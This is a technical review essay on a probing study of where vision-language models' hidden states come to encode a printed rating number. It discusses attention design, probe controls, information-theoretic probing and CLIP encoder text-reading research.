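3. Take the breakthrough layer as the first layer above 95% after which no deeper layer falls below it. Take the saturation layer as the first layer within 0.5 percentage points of the best one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times, and report the median of each landmark with the range that contains 95% of the results.

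This needs no retraining, but it leaves out the variation that retraining would cause. The margin of 0.5 points is somewhat arbitrary, but it equals 21 images, so one or two images can rarely decide the result. Applying the margin to the published accuracies without resampling moves saturation to L7 in MiniCPM-V-4 and L8 in Qwen3.5-4B. It also narrows the range to L12–L14 in Qwen3-VL-4B and L7–L12 in Gemma 4 E4B, but saturation in Gemma 3 4B could still be anywhere from L13 to L34.

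The breakthrough range would often depend on the accuracy at a layer that Shalankin doesn't report. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B is clearly above 95% at L7. Many of the resamples would put its breakthrough at L6 if its accuracy there was 94.9%, but almost none would if it was 80%.

### Does model size or attention design set the layer?

Shalankin suggests that attention architecture, not model size, mainly determines where the number becomes separable. The study can't rule out size, because the five probed models all have about four billion parameters, with the partial exception of Gemma 4 E4B. That model has 4.5 billion "effective" parameters and 8 billion in total, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Most of the difference consists of lookup tables that give each layer a small extra vector for every token. Shalankin also tested the ratings of the larger Qwen3-VL-8B,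 but only through an online service that did not give access to its hidden states.

The Gemma 3 family would allow a much cleaner test of size, because its 4B, 12B and 27B models share one frozen vision encoder and the same attention pattern (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). In vision encoders, at least, size may have little effect on the relative depth at which printed words become separable. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes a sharp rise in probe accuracy for printed words around the second half of the layers in encoders of several sizes.

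The evidence that attention design explains the order of breakthroughs is also weak. Shalankin labels three of the probed models as using full attention, which lets a token attend to all earlier positions at every layer. The earliest (L4) and latest (L12) listed breakthroughs both occur in these models. The two models labeled "hybrid" fall in between, at L6 and L8.

One of the labels is also wrong. Gemma 3 has five local layers for every global one. In a local layer, each text token can attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, while a global layer has no such limit. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the global layers of Gemma 3 4B as 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, numbered as they are here. Gemma 4 E4B has the same five-to-one pattern, with a window of 512 tokens. Qwen3.5-4B repeats a group of four layers. Three use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention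 that compresses everything before the current token into a fixed-size summary, and the fourth uses full attention.

With the label corrected, the printed number becomes separable at a layer with global or full attention in all three hybrid models (L6 in Gemma 4 E4B, L8 in Qwen3.5-4B and L12 in Gemma 3 4B). Such layers make up between a seventh and a quarter of each model, so three layers chosen at random, one per model, would all be of this type only about 0.6% of the time. This is suggestive, but it is easy to find a pattern in three models after seeing the results. The pattern would make the most sense if the probes used the last token, because that token depends on attention for information about the image.

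Saturation matches the global or full-attention layers less well. Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B both saturate at such a layer, L12, but so does MiniCPM-V-4, which has full attention in every layer. Gemma 3 4B saturates at L34, a local layer. Shalankin connects Gemma 4 E4B's early breakthrough to its global layers at L6 and L12, but the second step can be only about one percentage point, and without accuracies for the layers between them, it is unclear whether that step happened at L12 or gradually.

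The two Gemma models show most clearly that the order of local and global layers does not fully explain where the printed number becomes separable. Both models have their first two global layers at L6 and L12, but Gemma 4 E4B reaches 99.0% at L6, while Gemma 3 4B does not exceed 95% until L12.

### Does the window hide any of the image?

A global layer can supply information unavailable to a local layer only if the input is longer than the local layer's window. In Gemma 3 4B that window is 1,024 tokens, and Shalankin's input almost certainly fits within it, since the image takes up 256 tokens and the prompt a few dozen. Unless the study used the model's optional extra crops, the last token can therefore attend to the whole image at every layer.

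For Gemma 4 E4B, the answer depends on the image token budget, which Shalankin does not report. The model resizes each image to fit this budget, and each token covers a 48-by-48-pixel square of the resized image. For a square photograph, the number of tokens per side is the square root of the budget, rounded down.

| Token budget | Image tokens | Resized image | Height of 100-pixel type |
|---|---|---|---|
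| 280 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 768 × 768 pixels | 38 pixels |
| 1,120 | 33 × 33 = 1,089 | 1,584 × 1,584 pixels | 77 pixels |

lucianommartins, in *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280 to 1120*, proposed changing the default on the model's Hugging Face page, so either value is possible. With 280, the image and prompt fit within the 512-token window, and global layers do not reveal any extra part of the picture to the last token.

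With 1,120 image tokens, the last token can directly access only about the bottom 14 of the 33 rows in a local layer. Information about print higher up can reach it only through intermediate tokens or at the global layer, L6. A last-token probe at L5 should therefore do better on print near the bottom of the photograph than near the top. Shalankin randomized the print's position, so the existing predictions are enough to check this.

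Even at the smaller budget, global layers could also matter because training includes inputs much longer than the window. Only global layers can move information directly over long distances, so they may learn to specialize in retrieval and keep doing it on short inputs, even when local layers can access the same information.

The larger budget would also give Gemma 4 E4B more than four times as many image tokens as Gemma 3 4B, and its type would be 77 pixels high instead of 44. Sharper print could well become separable earlier for reasons unrelated to attention. The smaller budget would give both models 256 image tokens and leave the type slightly smaller in Gemma 4 E4B, so resolution would not explain why the number became separable earlier in that model.

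Gemma 4 E4B's vision encoder has about 150 million parameters, compared with 417 million in Gemma 3 4B, so a larger encoder cannot explain why the printed number becomes separable earlier in Gemma 4 E4B. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM V 4 GPTQ* states that MiniCPM-V-4 combines a 400-million-parameter encoder from the SigLIP2 family with a three-billion-parameter language model. Its encoder is close in size to Gemma 3 4B's, which also comes from the SigLIP family, but MiniCPM-V-4 passes 95% at least five layers earlier. Because the five models differ in their encoders, projectors, training data and attention, the study cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

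### Are neighboring numbers close together?

When a probe gets a number wrong, it tends to predict a neighboring one, such as 6 instead of 8. Shalankin found that 50% to 100% of errors at intermediate layers were of this kind. The baseline is 33.3%, because 10 of the 30 possible pairs of a correct number and a wrong prediction are neighbors.

Shalankin takes this as a sign that the hidden states encode an ordered scale instead of six unrelated categories. A linear probe could read such a scale from a single direction. Let x be a hidden state's position along that direction, with images of each number a clustered around x = a. If the probe gives each number the score

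a·x − a²/2

the highest score goes to the number nearest to x. At x = 7.3, the scores for 6, 8 and 10 are 25.8, 26.4 and 23.0, so the probe predicts 8. A little noise along this direction would turn 8 into 6 or 10, but rarely into 0.

The percentages are hard to evaluate without the number of errors. If errors were spread evenly, a layer with one error would have a one-in-three chance of having 100% of its errors between neighbors. A layer with 12 errors would have an 18% chance of having at least half between neighbors. With 70 errors, 50% would be about three standard errors above the baseline, which is good evidence that the errors are not spread evenly.

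Shape is another possible explanation, since 6 and 8 look alike and are also neighbors on the scale. The full table of errors could help distinguish the two explanations. The digits 0 and 8 are both closed, rounded figures but are far apart in value, so confusions between them should be fairly common if the hidden states encode shape and rare if they encode magnitude.

### How many dimensions does the number occupy?

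Shalankin also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At or near saturation, the first component explained 24.6% of the variance in Qwen3-VL-4B (at L14, down from 33.6% at L10) and 11.7% in MiniCPM-V-4. Shalankin concludes that the number is spread over multiple dimensions.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the analysis used the raw hidden states, which vary with everything in the photographs. If the number lay along a single direction and accounted for 5% of the variance, the first component could still explain 20%, all of it from differences between streets. Shalankin acknowledges that these hidden states mix the number with other visual information, and says this is why the shares are so much lower than the 72.9% that Steinberg and Gal found for differences between hidden states with and without text.

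A two-dimensional map of the hidden states has the same problem. Shalankin made one with UMAP, which tries to keep similar vectors close together, and found that the six numbers overlapped heavily. The silhouette score was 0.14 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 means compact, well-separated groups and around 0 means overlapping ones. But two versions of one photograph may be much more similar than photographs of two different streets with the same printed number. UMAP would then group the points by photograph, even if one direction separated the numbers perfectly.

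A signal can also be small and still easy for a probe to find. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between hidden states with and without the print is 0.999 at L15. If the two vectors have equal length, they differ by about 4.5% of that length. The probe had already reached 98.3% accuracy at L12.

A more direct measurement is to average the hidden states over all 700 photographs for each number, which gives six mean vectors. Because the design is balanced, every photograph contributes once to each mean, so differences between the scenes largely cancel out. The first principal component would explain 100% of the variance among the means if they lay on a straight line, and 20% if all six were equally far apart, since six points span at most five dimensions.

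## Does near-perfect probe accuracy mean the model can read?

When a probe identifies the printed number in 98% of images a third of the way through a model, it is tempting to conclude that the model has read the number by that point. Written out, the argument is:

1. A linear probe recovers the printed number from the hidden states at layer k.
2. A probe could do that only if the model had already recognized the text.
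3. Therefore, the model reads text by layer k.

The near-perfect accuracies show that the probe can tell the six classes apart, but it can do this even if the model can't read. Reading, in the sense of OCR, means working out which characters are in an image, including strings that are new to the reader. A six-class probe needs only hidden states that differ consistently between six kinds of picture.

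Shalankin draws this distinction in a caveat, writing that near-perfect classification "demonstrates linear separability, not general OCR" and that text reading "remains a hypothesis". The rest of the study is less careful, and the section that reports the accuracies is titled "Where Text Reading Emerges".

The researcher supplies the probe's labels. The probe would be just as accurate if the labels were the letters A to F, because training can match the same patterns to any labels. Its accuracy therefore can't show whether the model has connected the shape of an 8 with the character "8" it would write in an answer.

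### What does it take to tell six numbers apart?

A probe that perfectly identifies which of six equally common numbers is printed recovers log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of information. That is less than a fifth of the 13.3 bits in an arbitrary four-digit number (0000 to 9999), and a random string of eight lowercase letters contains 37.6 bits. The probe's accuracy is also no evidence about whether the model can read the rest of the printed line, "Rate this image as", because those words appear in every image and a probe can't test for something that never varies.

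The print is also uniform, always black type of one size on a white box, so a few crude shape detectors would be enough for near-perfect probe accuracy. Suppose a vision encoder counts only four features of the printed digits. Every line ends in "/10", which adds a full-height loop and a "1" to the counts for each line.

| Printed number | Small upper loops | Small lower loops | Full-height loops | "1" strokes |
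|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The six rows are corners of a four-dimensional cube, so flat boundaries separate them and a linear probe scores 100%. The counts do not depend on where the line appears, and averaging over image tokens only rescales them. But a 3, a 5 or a 7 gives the same counts as a 2, and a 9 gives the same counts as a 4, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, could tell a 7 from a 2 with these features. Real encoders surely compute much more than these counts, but the six-class accuracy doesn't prove it.

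Text width is a weaker shortcut. The number 10 has two characters and the others have one, so width identifies every 10. For the other five numbers it leaves a one-in-five guess, and the accuracy is

1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/5 = 33.3%

Width could explain the lowest part of an accuracy curve, but not the 59% that MiniCPM-V-4 reaches at L3, let alone 98%.

A small cybersecurity model shows the gap between naming and reading. In a test described in *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), the model correctly named the software tool in a screenshot on 48 of 50 items, including all 28 in which no accepted name of the tool was visible. It was right every time for Metasploit and hashcat, yet its transcriptions contained only 14% of the words on the screen for Metasploit and 33% for hashcat. Layout or a few telltale words were apparently enough to identify the tool.

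### Reasons to think the models do read

Random placement makes the task hard for a linear classifier on raw pixels, which has one weight for each pixel location. If the line can appear anywhere, a given location is about as likely to hold part of a 6 as part of an 8, so fixed templates are nearly useless. Total ink doesn't help much either, because two digits differ by perhaps a few hundred dark pixels out of 4.2 million, and street photographs differ in brightness by far more than that. So some part of the network must detect the digit's shape wherever it appears.

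Such models can also clearly read. In Shalankin's rating experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the printed number as its score whenever that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8. To do this, a model must connect the printed shape with the character. Shalankin did not probe this model, but the ratings of all five probed models also shifted with the printed number. Qwen2-VL-2B, which is older and also general-purpose, transcribed 93% of the words in the screenshots from *VectraYX-Vision-1B*.

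The models can read by the time they answer, but it is uncertain what particular layers encode. At layer 7, the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-4B might encode which character is present, or only loops and strokes that later layers turn into a character. A six-class probe can reach 98.5% accuracy in either case.

### Which controls would narrow this down?

Several tests can exclude particular explanations for a high accuracy. Shalankin reports none of them for the probes.

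| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Leakage between training and test images, coding errors | Any real difference between the pictures |
| Blank rectangles as wide as the text | Width | Character shape |
| Linear classifier on raw pixels | A task that needs no network | Shape detectors in the network |
| Untrained network | Separability that comes from the architecture alone | Learned features unrelated to text |
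| New fonts and languages | Reliance on one typeface or one way of writing a number | Recognition of only a few known values |
| Character probes on unseen strings | Recognition of whole familiar strings | Whether the model uses the information |

**Shuffled labels.** If a researcher randomly reassigns the training labels and retrains the probe, accuracy on the test images should fall to chance. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports this check on every layer of three vision models, using 1,000 classes. Accuracy stayed between 0.02% and 0.20% (chance was 0.1%). The check can't detect shape matching, because shuffling breaks the link between label and shape as well as the link between label and meaning.

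Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more demanding control. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. In their control task, each distinct word receives one random tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. They call the drop from the real accuracy to the control accuracy "selectivity". A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

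This design fails with only six printed numbers. If each number receives a different random label, the control is the original task with the classes renamed, so selectivity is zero no matter how well the hidden states encode the numbers. If the labels are drawn independently, only about four distinct labels are used on average, so some numbers share a label. Hidden states that separate all six numbers would usually separate these merged groups too, unless the numbers lie in order along a single line. Belinkov notes that such control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them elsewhere.

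A better approach is to build the control around a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that might score well using only a hidden state's position in the text. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves only what position can predict about the labels. The equivalent for printed numbers would keep the label of every 10 and shuffle the labels of the single digits. A probe trained on these labels should reach 33.3%, and only accuracy above that would be evidence that a probe trained on the real labels uses more than the number's width.

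The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the target property, but this standard is too lenient for printed text. The loop counts in the invented example would easily pass the width control, although they can't distinguish a 7 from a 2.

**Blank rectangles.** In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested the effect of width directly. They probed vision encoders for the number of letters in a word, which can be inferred from the word's width. They then replaced each word with a blank rectangle in the same style and position, as tall as the text and with a width proportional to the number of characters. They rescaled both accuracies so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, and subtracted the rectangle score from the text score.

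If accuracy is rescaled so that 16.7% becomes 0% and 100% stays at 100%, a rectangle probe for Shalankin's numbers could reach (33.3 − 16.7) / (100 − 16.7) = 20%. Gemma 3 4B's 98.3% at L12 becomes 98%, which is 78 points higher.

A classifier trained on raw pixels shows how much of the task can be done without a network. Hajnal (2025), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, tested images of single handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. For 38 of the 45 pairs of digits, a hyperplane in pixel space perfectly separates the two digits in the 60,000 training images. Among the even digits, only 2 and 8 can't be separated. No digit can be separated from all nine others at once, so the pairwise result makes the task look easier than it is.

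A pixel classifier should do much worse on Shalankin's images than on MNIST, because MNIST digits sit near the center of a small frame, while Shalankin's printed text moves around a large photograph. The test is still worth running because it could expose a mistake in the text placement. Shalankin fixed the random seed for the placement, and if the code reset that seed before each image, the text would appear in the same place every time and a pixel classifier would score close to 100%.

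An untrained network can preserve much of the information in its input. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's contextual layers with untrained ones but kept its trained word vectors, a linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy at tagging parts of speech, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers. Without this baseline, a reader would credit most of the trained layers' accuracy to their training.

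The test can be run in two ways on a vision-language model. Randomizing only the language model's blocks shows whether their training matters for the rise in accuracy. In an untrained block, attention is close to uniform, so the last token receives roughly the average of the tokens before it. If a trained vision encoder already makes the number separable, a probe on that average might do well even with an untrained language model. Randomizing the encoder too shows what the architecture alone contributes.

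The size of the gap between trained and random weights needs careful interpretation. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers, and found that the gain from training varied between architectures. Random weights also differ from trained ones in many ways at once, so the study used controls that copy a single property of the trained weights onto random ones.

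A probe trained on one typeface should still work on others if it relies on which characters are printed. Shalankin's rating experiments included three other wordings, such as "Score: 8/10" and "8/10". Testing the existing probes on those images would at least show whether they depend on the original wording.

Replacing the digit with "eight", "acht" or "VIII" is a harder test. If a probe trained only on the digit 8 labeled these images 8, similar shapes could not explain the result. A failure would be less informative, because the model might recognize both "8" and "eight" at that layer without representing them in the same way.

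### Could a probe recognize a 7?

The six-class probe has no row of weights for 7, so it can't answer 7. On an image with a 7, the softmax still divides all the probability among 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and it may give one of them 99%.

A regression probe doesn't have this limit. It computes a single value, w·h + b, which can be 7 even if no training image had that label. If the hidden states encode magnitude, an image of a 7 should produce a value near 7. If they instead encode loop counts, as in the invented example, a 7 would produce the same value as a 2.

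The existing images allow a similar test without any new odd numbers. A researcher could train the regression on five of the numbers and apply it to the sixth. Suppose the number left out is 8. If the hidden states follow an ordered scale, the prediction should be near 8. If the six numbers are unrelated categories, all equally far apart, a regression with an L2 penalty predicts the average of the five training values:

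(0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 10) / 5 = 4.4

If the hidden states reflect shape, and an 8 looks most like a 0 and a 6, the prediction for 8 should fall between 0 and 6. Leaving out 4 would be a poor choice because, if the digits were unrelated categories, the expected prediction would be 5.2, which is hard to distinguish from 4 when the regression is noisy.

Success in this test would show that a linear probe can recover the number's value, which is a stronger result than six-way separability. It would not show that the model can transcribe text such as a street sign, because the test covers only values on a scale from 0 to 10.

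### From six classes to open text

A probe tests transcription only if it has to output strings it wasn't trained on. For four-digit numbers, a classifier with a class for each number would need 10,000 rows of weights and training examples of every number. Four ten-way probes, one for each digit position, need only 40 rows in total, or about 102,000 trainable values for hidden states with 2,560 entries. These probes can be trained on a few thousand numbers and tested on others.

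Each digit must occur in each position during training, since a position's probe can't output a digit it never had as a label. Only the combinations of digits are new. Chance accuracy is 10% per digit and 0.01% for the whole number. If each digit's probe were right 98.3% of the time and the errors were independent, the probes would get the whole number right 93.4% of the time.

This task requires more of the hidden states as well as the probe. A vector that distinguishes 4071 from 1704 has to encode which digits are present and their order. If each image token encoded only its digit, averaging the tokens would give the same vector for both numbers.

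The strings should be random, because a model can guess familiar words from partial evidence. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) gives an example in which three systems transcribed a natural text perfectly. On random text, PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional OCR system, still identified most of the words, but the specialized model DeepSeek-OCR and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL 72B got hardly any right. This is a single case, and Qwen2.5-VL is a generation older than the models Shalankin probed, but it shows how ordinary text can make a model seem to read better than it does. Random digits avoid this problem because no digit helps predict the next.

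A linear probe can handle text of any length by running at every position along a line. It gives each position, or frame, a score for every character and for a "blank". The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) rule then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so the frames h, h, blank, e, y, y become "hey". As *Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025) describes, training considers all the frame sequences that collapse to the correct text, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins.

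Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, used such a probe on frozen vision encoders and tested it on unseen lines from six handwriting collections. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. Their best encoder, MAE, had an error rate of 11.2% with the linear probe. Because the probe had to output each line character by character, this is much better evidence of text recognition than a perfect score on six known numbers.

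### When a probe fails

The opposite mistake is to conclude that text is absent because a linear probe can't decode it. Belinkov lists studies that draw this kind of conclusion from low probe accuracy.

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza show how wrong it can be. They gave the same frozen vectors to three kinds of decoder: a linear probe, a BiLSTM (a small recurrent network that combines information from the whole line in both directions before it predicts characters), and a language model with 200 million parameters. The table gives the average character error rates for three encoders, which learned from the same handwriting in different ways.

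| Encoder | Training method | Linear probe | BiLSTM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Reconstruct hidden parts of the image | 11.2% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| SigLIP | Match images to their transcriptions | 44.0% | 14.5% | 15.4% |
| MoCo-v3 | Match two altered versions of an image | 78.3% | 19.2% | 9.3% |

If we used only the linear probe, MoCo-v3 would appear to have lost most of the text. But the other readers recover more than 80% of the characters from the same vectors. The ranking of the encoders also depends on the reader, since SigLIP beats MoCo-v3 with two of the readers and loses with the third.

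The same caution applies to the layers before a breakthrough. MiniCPM-V-4's 59% accuracy at L3 means a linear probe can't reliably identify the number there. A nonlinear probe might, in which case the number would become linearly separable at L4, but the model could have recognized it earlier.

### How powerful should a probe be?

The handwriting results can support two conclusions. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza argue that MoCo-v3's vectors are uninformative at each position and that the BiLSTM reconstructs most of the text. Alternatively, the text may have been in the vectors all along, spread over several positions, and the linear probe was too weak to extract it. This is part of a long-running dispute about probes.

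The argument for weak probes is that a strong one can learn the task by itself. The main evidence is the low selectivity that Hewitt and Liang found for probes with hidden layers. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the strongest probe available. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate I(T;R), the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. A probe gives a lower bound:

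I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and H_q(T|R) is the probe's average cross-entropy loss. A probe with a lower loss brings the bound closer to the true value, so a deliberately weak probe makes the estimate worse.

Shalankin reports accuracies instead of losses, but Fano's inequality gives a similar bound. If a probe for six equally common numbers is wrong with probability e, the hidden states contain at least

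log₂ 6 − H(e) − e × log₂ 5

bits about the number, where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. For MiniCPM-V-4 the bound is:

| Layer | Accuracy | Minimum information | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3 | 59% | 0.66 bits | 2.58 bits |
| L4 | 93.8% | 2.11 bits | 2.58 bits |
| L7 | 99.71% | 2.55 bits | 2.58 bits |

The hidden states at L3 could contain anywhere from a quarter of the information to all of it, but by L7 the amount is almost certain.

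But the argument for strong probes, taken to its limit, makes layers irrelevant. Pimentel and colleagues point out that if no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence, and a perfect probe reveals nothing about the model. The same applies to printed text. A researcher could train a complete OCR system as the probe on all the image tokens at L0. If the tokens preserve enough detail, the probe would recover the number there, and every model's breakthrough layer would be L0.

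Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that researchers should study how easy information is to extract. They say this ease still lacks a rigorous definition, with the possible exception of Xu and colleagues' usable information. They also criticize control tasks because the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors those that are bad at memorizing, even though memorization is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds an experimental objection, which is that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes used a randomly initialized model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

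*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise that penalizes complex probes. It measures how many bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Without a probe, the 4,200 printed numbers take 10,857 bits. An accurate probe shortens the message, but its complexity adds bits, so a layer scores best if a simple probe is enough. A similar but easier test is to retrain Shalankin's probes on 20 photographs, then 50, then 100. Two layers that both reach 99% with 560 training photographs might differ greatly in accuracy with 20.

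A linear probe is the better default for plotting accuracy by layer, because the plot shows where the number becomes easy to extract. Claiming that a layer lacks the number requires a stronger probe. Reporting results from both would show whether linear probe accuracy jumps because the information reaches the probed position at that layer or only because it changes form there.

Comparisons between layers can hold when the probe changes, even if the absolute scores shift. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced their linear decoder with a much wider one, the sign of the difference between trained and random weights stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases. But small differences in accuracy are unreliable. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second on parts of speech but 5.4 points lower in selectivity. They suggest that word identity is easier to extract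 from the first layer, and that the probe used it as a shortcut.

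## Is the text already readable in the vision encoder?

An image passes through the vision encoder before it reaches L0. Gemma 3 4B's encoder has 27 layers, so a probe at L12 tests the output of the 39th layer that processed the image. Shalankin probed only the language models, so the rise in accuracy between L4 and L12 could be the start of reading or a change in where and how the model stores text that the encoder has already recognized.

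### Printed words in CLIP's summary token

CLIP models learn from pairs of images and captions. Their vision encoder has one vector for each image patch and an extra one, the cls token, which collects information about the whole image. Training pulls the final cls token toward a vector for the matching caption.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues tested where printed words become separable in the cls token. They used photographs of 100 kinds of objects and printed the name of a different kind at a random location on each one, so a photograph of a banana might carry the word "firearm". At every encoder layer, they trained one linear probe to identify the object and another to identify the word.

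Object accuracy grows gradually from layer to layer, while word accuracy stays low in the early layers, climbs steeply in the second half, and ends above 99% in encoders of every size.

Hufe and colleagues also measured accuracy inside each layer. Attention consistently raised it, while the feed-forward networks tended to lower it. Only attention can bring information from the patches to the cls token, so word accuracy seems to rise because information arrives, not because the feed-forward networks make the information easier to separate. A single probe per layer cannot distinguish these two explanations.

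This interpretation is supported by measurements of attention heads, the attention computations that run in parallel within each layer. Hufe and colleagues printed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went from the cls token to the patches with text. In the smallest encoder, the heads with exceptionally high scores are all in the second half, and word accuracy starts to rise steeply only after them. Switching off selected text-related heads, at most 10.1% of the total, made CLIP up to 22 percentage points more accurate at naming objects that carried a misleading word. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than one point.

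A word may become readable in the patches at a different layer from the one where it reaches the cls token. Probing the last token of a language model has the same problem. Vision-language models usually discard the cls token and pass the patch vectors to the language model, so the patches matter more here.

### Which encoder layers give a language model usable text?

In *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the patches by building 24 vision-language models, each taking its image tokens from a different layer of the same 24-layer CLIP encoder. All 24 used a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and the same training procedure. TextVQA asks questions about text in photographs, OCRBench scores text reading out of 1,000, and POPE asks whether an object is present.

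| Encoder layer | TextVQA | OCRBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 24 | 70.2 |
| 8 | 8.8 | 25 | 76.2 |
| 11 | 10.7 | 32 | 79.2 |
| 12 | 16.6 | 70 | 80.6 |
| 14 | 22.9 | 130 | 82.0 |
| 18 | 31.4 | 200 | 84.3 |
| 19 | 18.3 | 121 | 81.5 |
| 20 | 32.1 | 211 | 84.8 |
| 23 | 33.7 | 233 | 84.0 |
| 24 | 30.6 | 197 | 83.7 |

Text scores barely change until layer 11, then rise quickly. By that layer, the object score has achieved about two-thirds of its total gain between layers 1 and 23, while the TextVQA score has achieved only a tenth. Objects and words show a similar contrast in the cls token, but here the language model takes the patches as input. The late rise in CLIP is therefore probably not just a delay in moving text information to the cls token.

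The early layers must still contain the text in some form, because the later layers have no other source for it. But the language model did not learn to extract it, even after training on about 1.2 million examples. A trained language model is much more powerful than a linear probe, so its failure suggests that the second half of the encoder does processing that the language model can't easily do itself. A larger model with more training might learn to do so.

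The drop at layer 19 shows that a single measurement can mislead. Layer 20 receives only the output of layer 19, so the text cannot disappear at one layer and return at the next. Either layer 19 holds the text in a form that is harder to use, or the training run for that layer went badly. Most of the other benchmarks also drop at layer 19, so the problem is not specific to text.

Text scores peak at layer 23, the next-to-last layer. Chen, Lin and colleagues attribute the decline at layer 24 to CLIP's training objective, which rewards matching the image to its caption. The final layer appears to lose some visual detail as a result.

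### Spelling, grammar and meaning

Karki and colleagues drew single words in varied fonts and sizes and trained probes for several properties. A probe for whole words does not show what the encoder represents about each word.

| Property | What the probe predicts | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Whether the word contains a given letter, with one probe per letter | 50% |
| Length | 3–5, 6–8, 9–11 or 12–14 letters | 25% |
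| Grammar | Noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 25% |
| Category | One of ten, such as animal, fruit or tool | 10% |
| Concreteness | Abstract or concrete | 50% |

Because chance accuracy differs between probes, they rescaled each accuracy to (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance), so 80% becomes 60% for a letter probe and 73% for the length probe. For length and concreteness, they also subtracted the score of the blank-rectangle control.

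In CLIP, spelling (letters and length) is separable early, grammar peaks at intermediate depth, and meaning (category and concreteness) becomes clear only at a depth of about 0.9, where 1 is the last layer. The grammar result is the hardest to interpret because word endings such as "-ly" identify many adverbs, so Karki and colleagues ran a second test with words that can be more than one part of speech, showing each in an image of a short phrase with the target word circled. The pattern across layers was similar.

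The letter probes come closer to testing for reading than a probe for six known numbers does. Each word appears in only one image, so a probe for the letter "e" is tested on words that were not in its training set. Word width could still help the probe, because longer words are more likely to contain any given letter, and the letter probes had no rectangle control. But width can't easily explain high accuracy, since many short words contain an "e" and many long ones don't.

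Whole words became recognizable at later layers than their spelling did. Karki and colleagues trained classifiers to identify 143 kinds of objects from either photographs or printed names. In CLIP, accuracy on photographs rose steeply from a depth of 0.4, and accuracy on printed names from 0.6. Classifiers trained on photographs and tested on printed names, or the reverse, worked noticeably only beyond a depth of 0.9.

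The same encoder can therefore have several breakthrough layers for printed text, depending on which labels the probe predicts. Shalankin's task requires only the shapes of one or two digits, so the early spelling results are the closest comparison. A probe could distinguish an 8 from a 6 well before the encoder represents the 8 as a quantity.

### Encoders trained without language

Karki and colleagues compared CLIP with DINO and MAE, two encoders of about the same size (a billion parameters) trained on the same images without captions. DINO is trained to produce similar vectors for different views of one image, and MAE is trained to reconstruct hidden patches. Both encoders contained strong information about spelling, weak information about grammar, and almost none about meaning. They could recognize photographs and printed names by 60 to 70% of the way through their layers, but a classifier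 trained on one kind of image failed on the other.

The training images contain printed text, so an encoder can learn letter shapes without knowing what any word means. The spelling results are therefore weaker evidence of reading. For the same reason, a probe for printed numbers might do very well on an encoder trained without language.

More training can partly replace captions. A DINO model with seven billion parameters, trained on eight billion images, developed a link between printed names and photographs. Increasing the model size from 300 million to two billion parameters, with the same two billion training images, mostly improved spelling. Both of these smaller models lost some accuracy on printed names in their deepest layers. Training the two-billion-parameter model on a selection of images rich in text prevented this decline.

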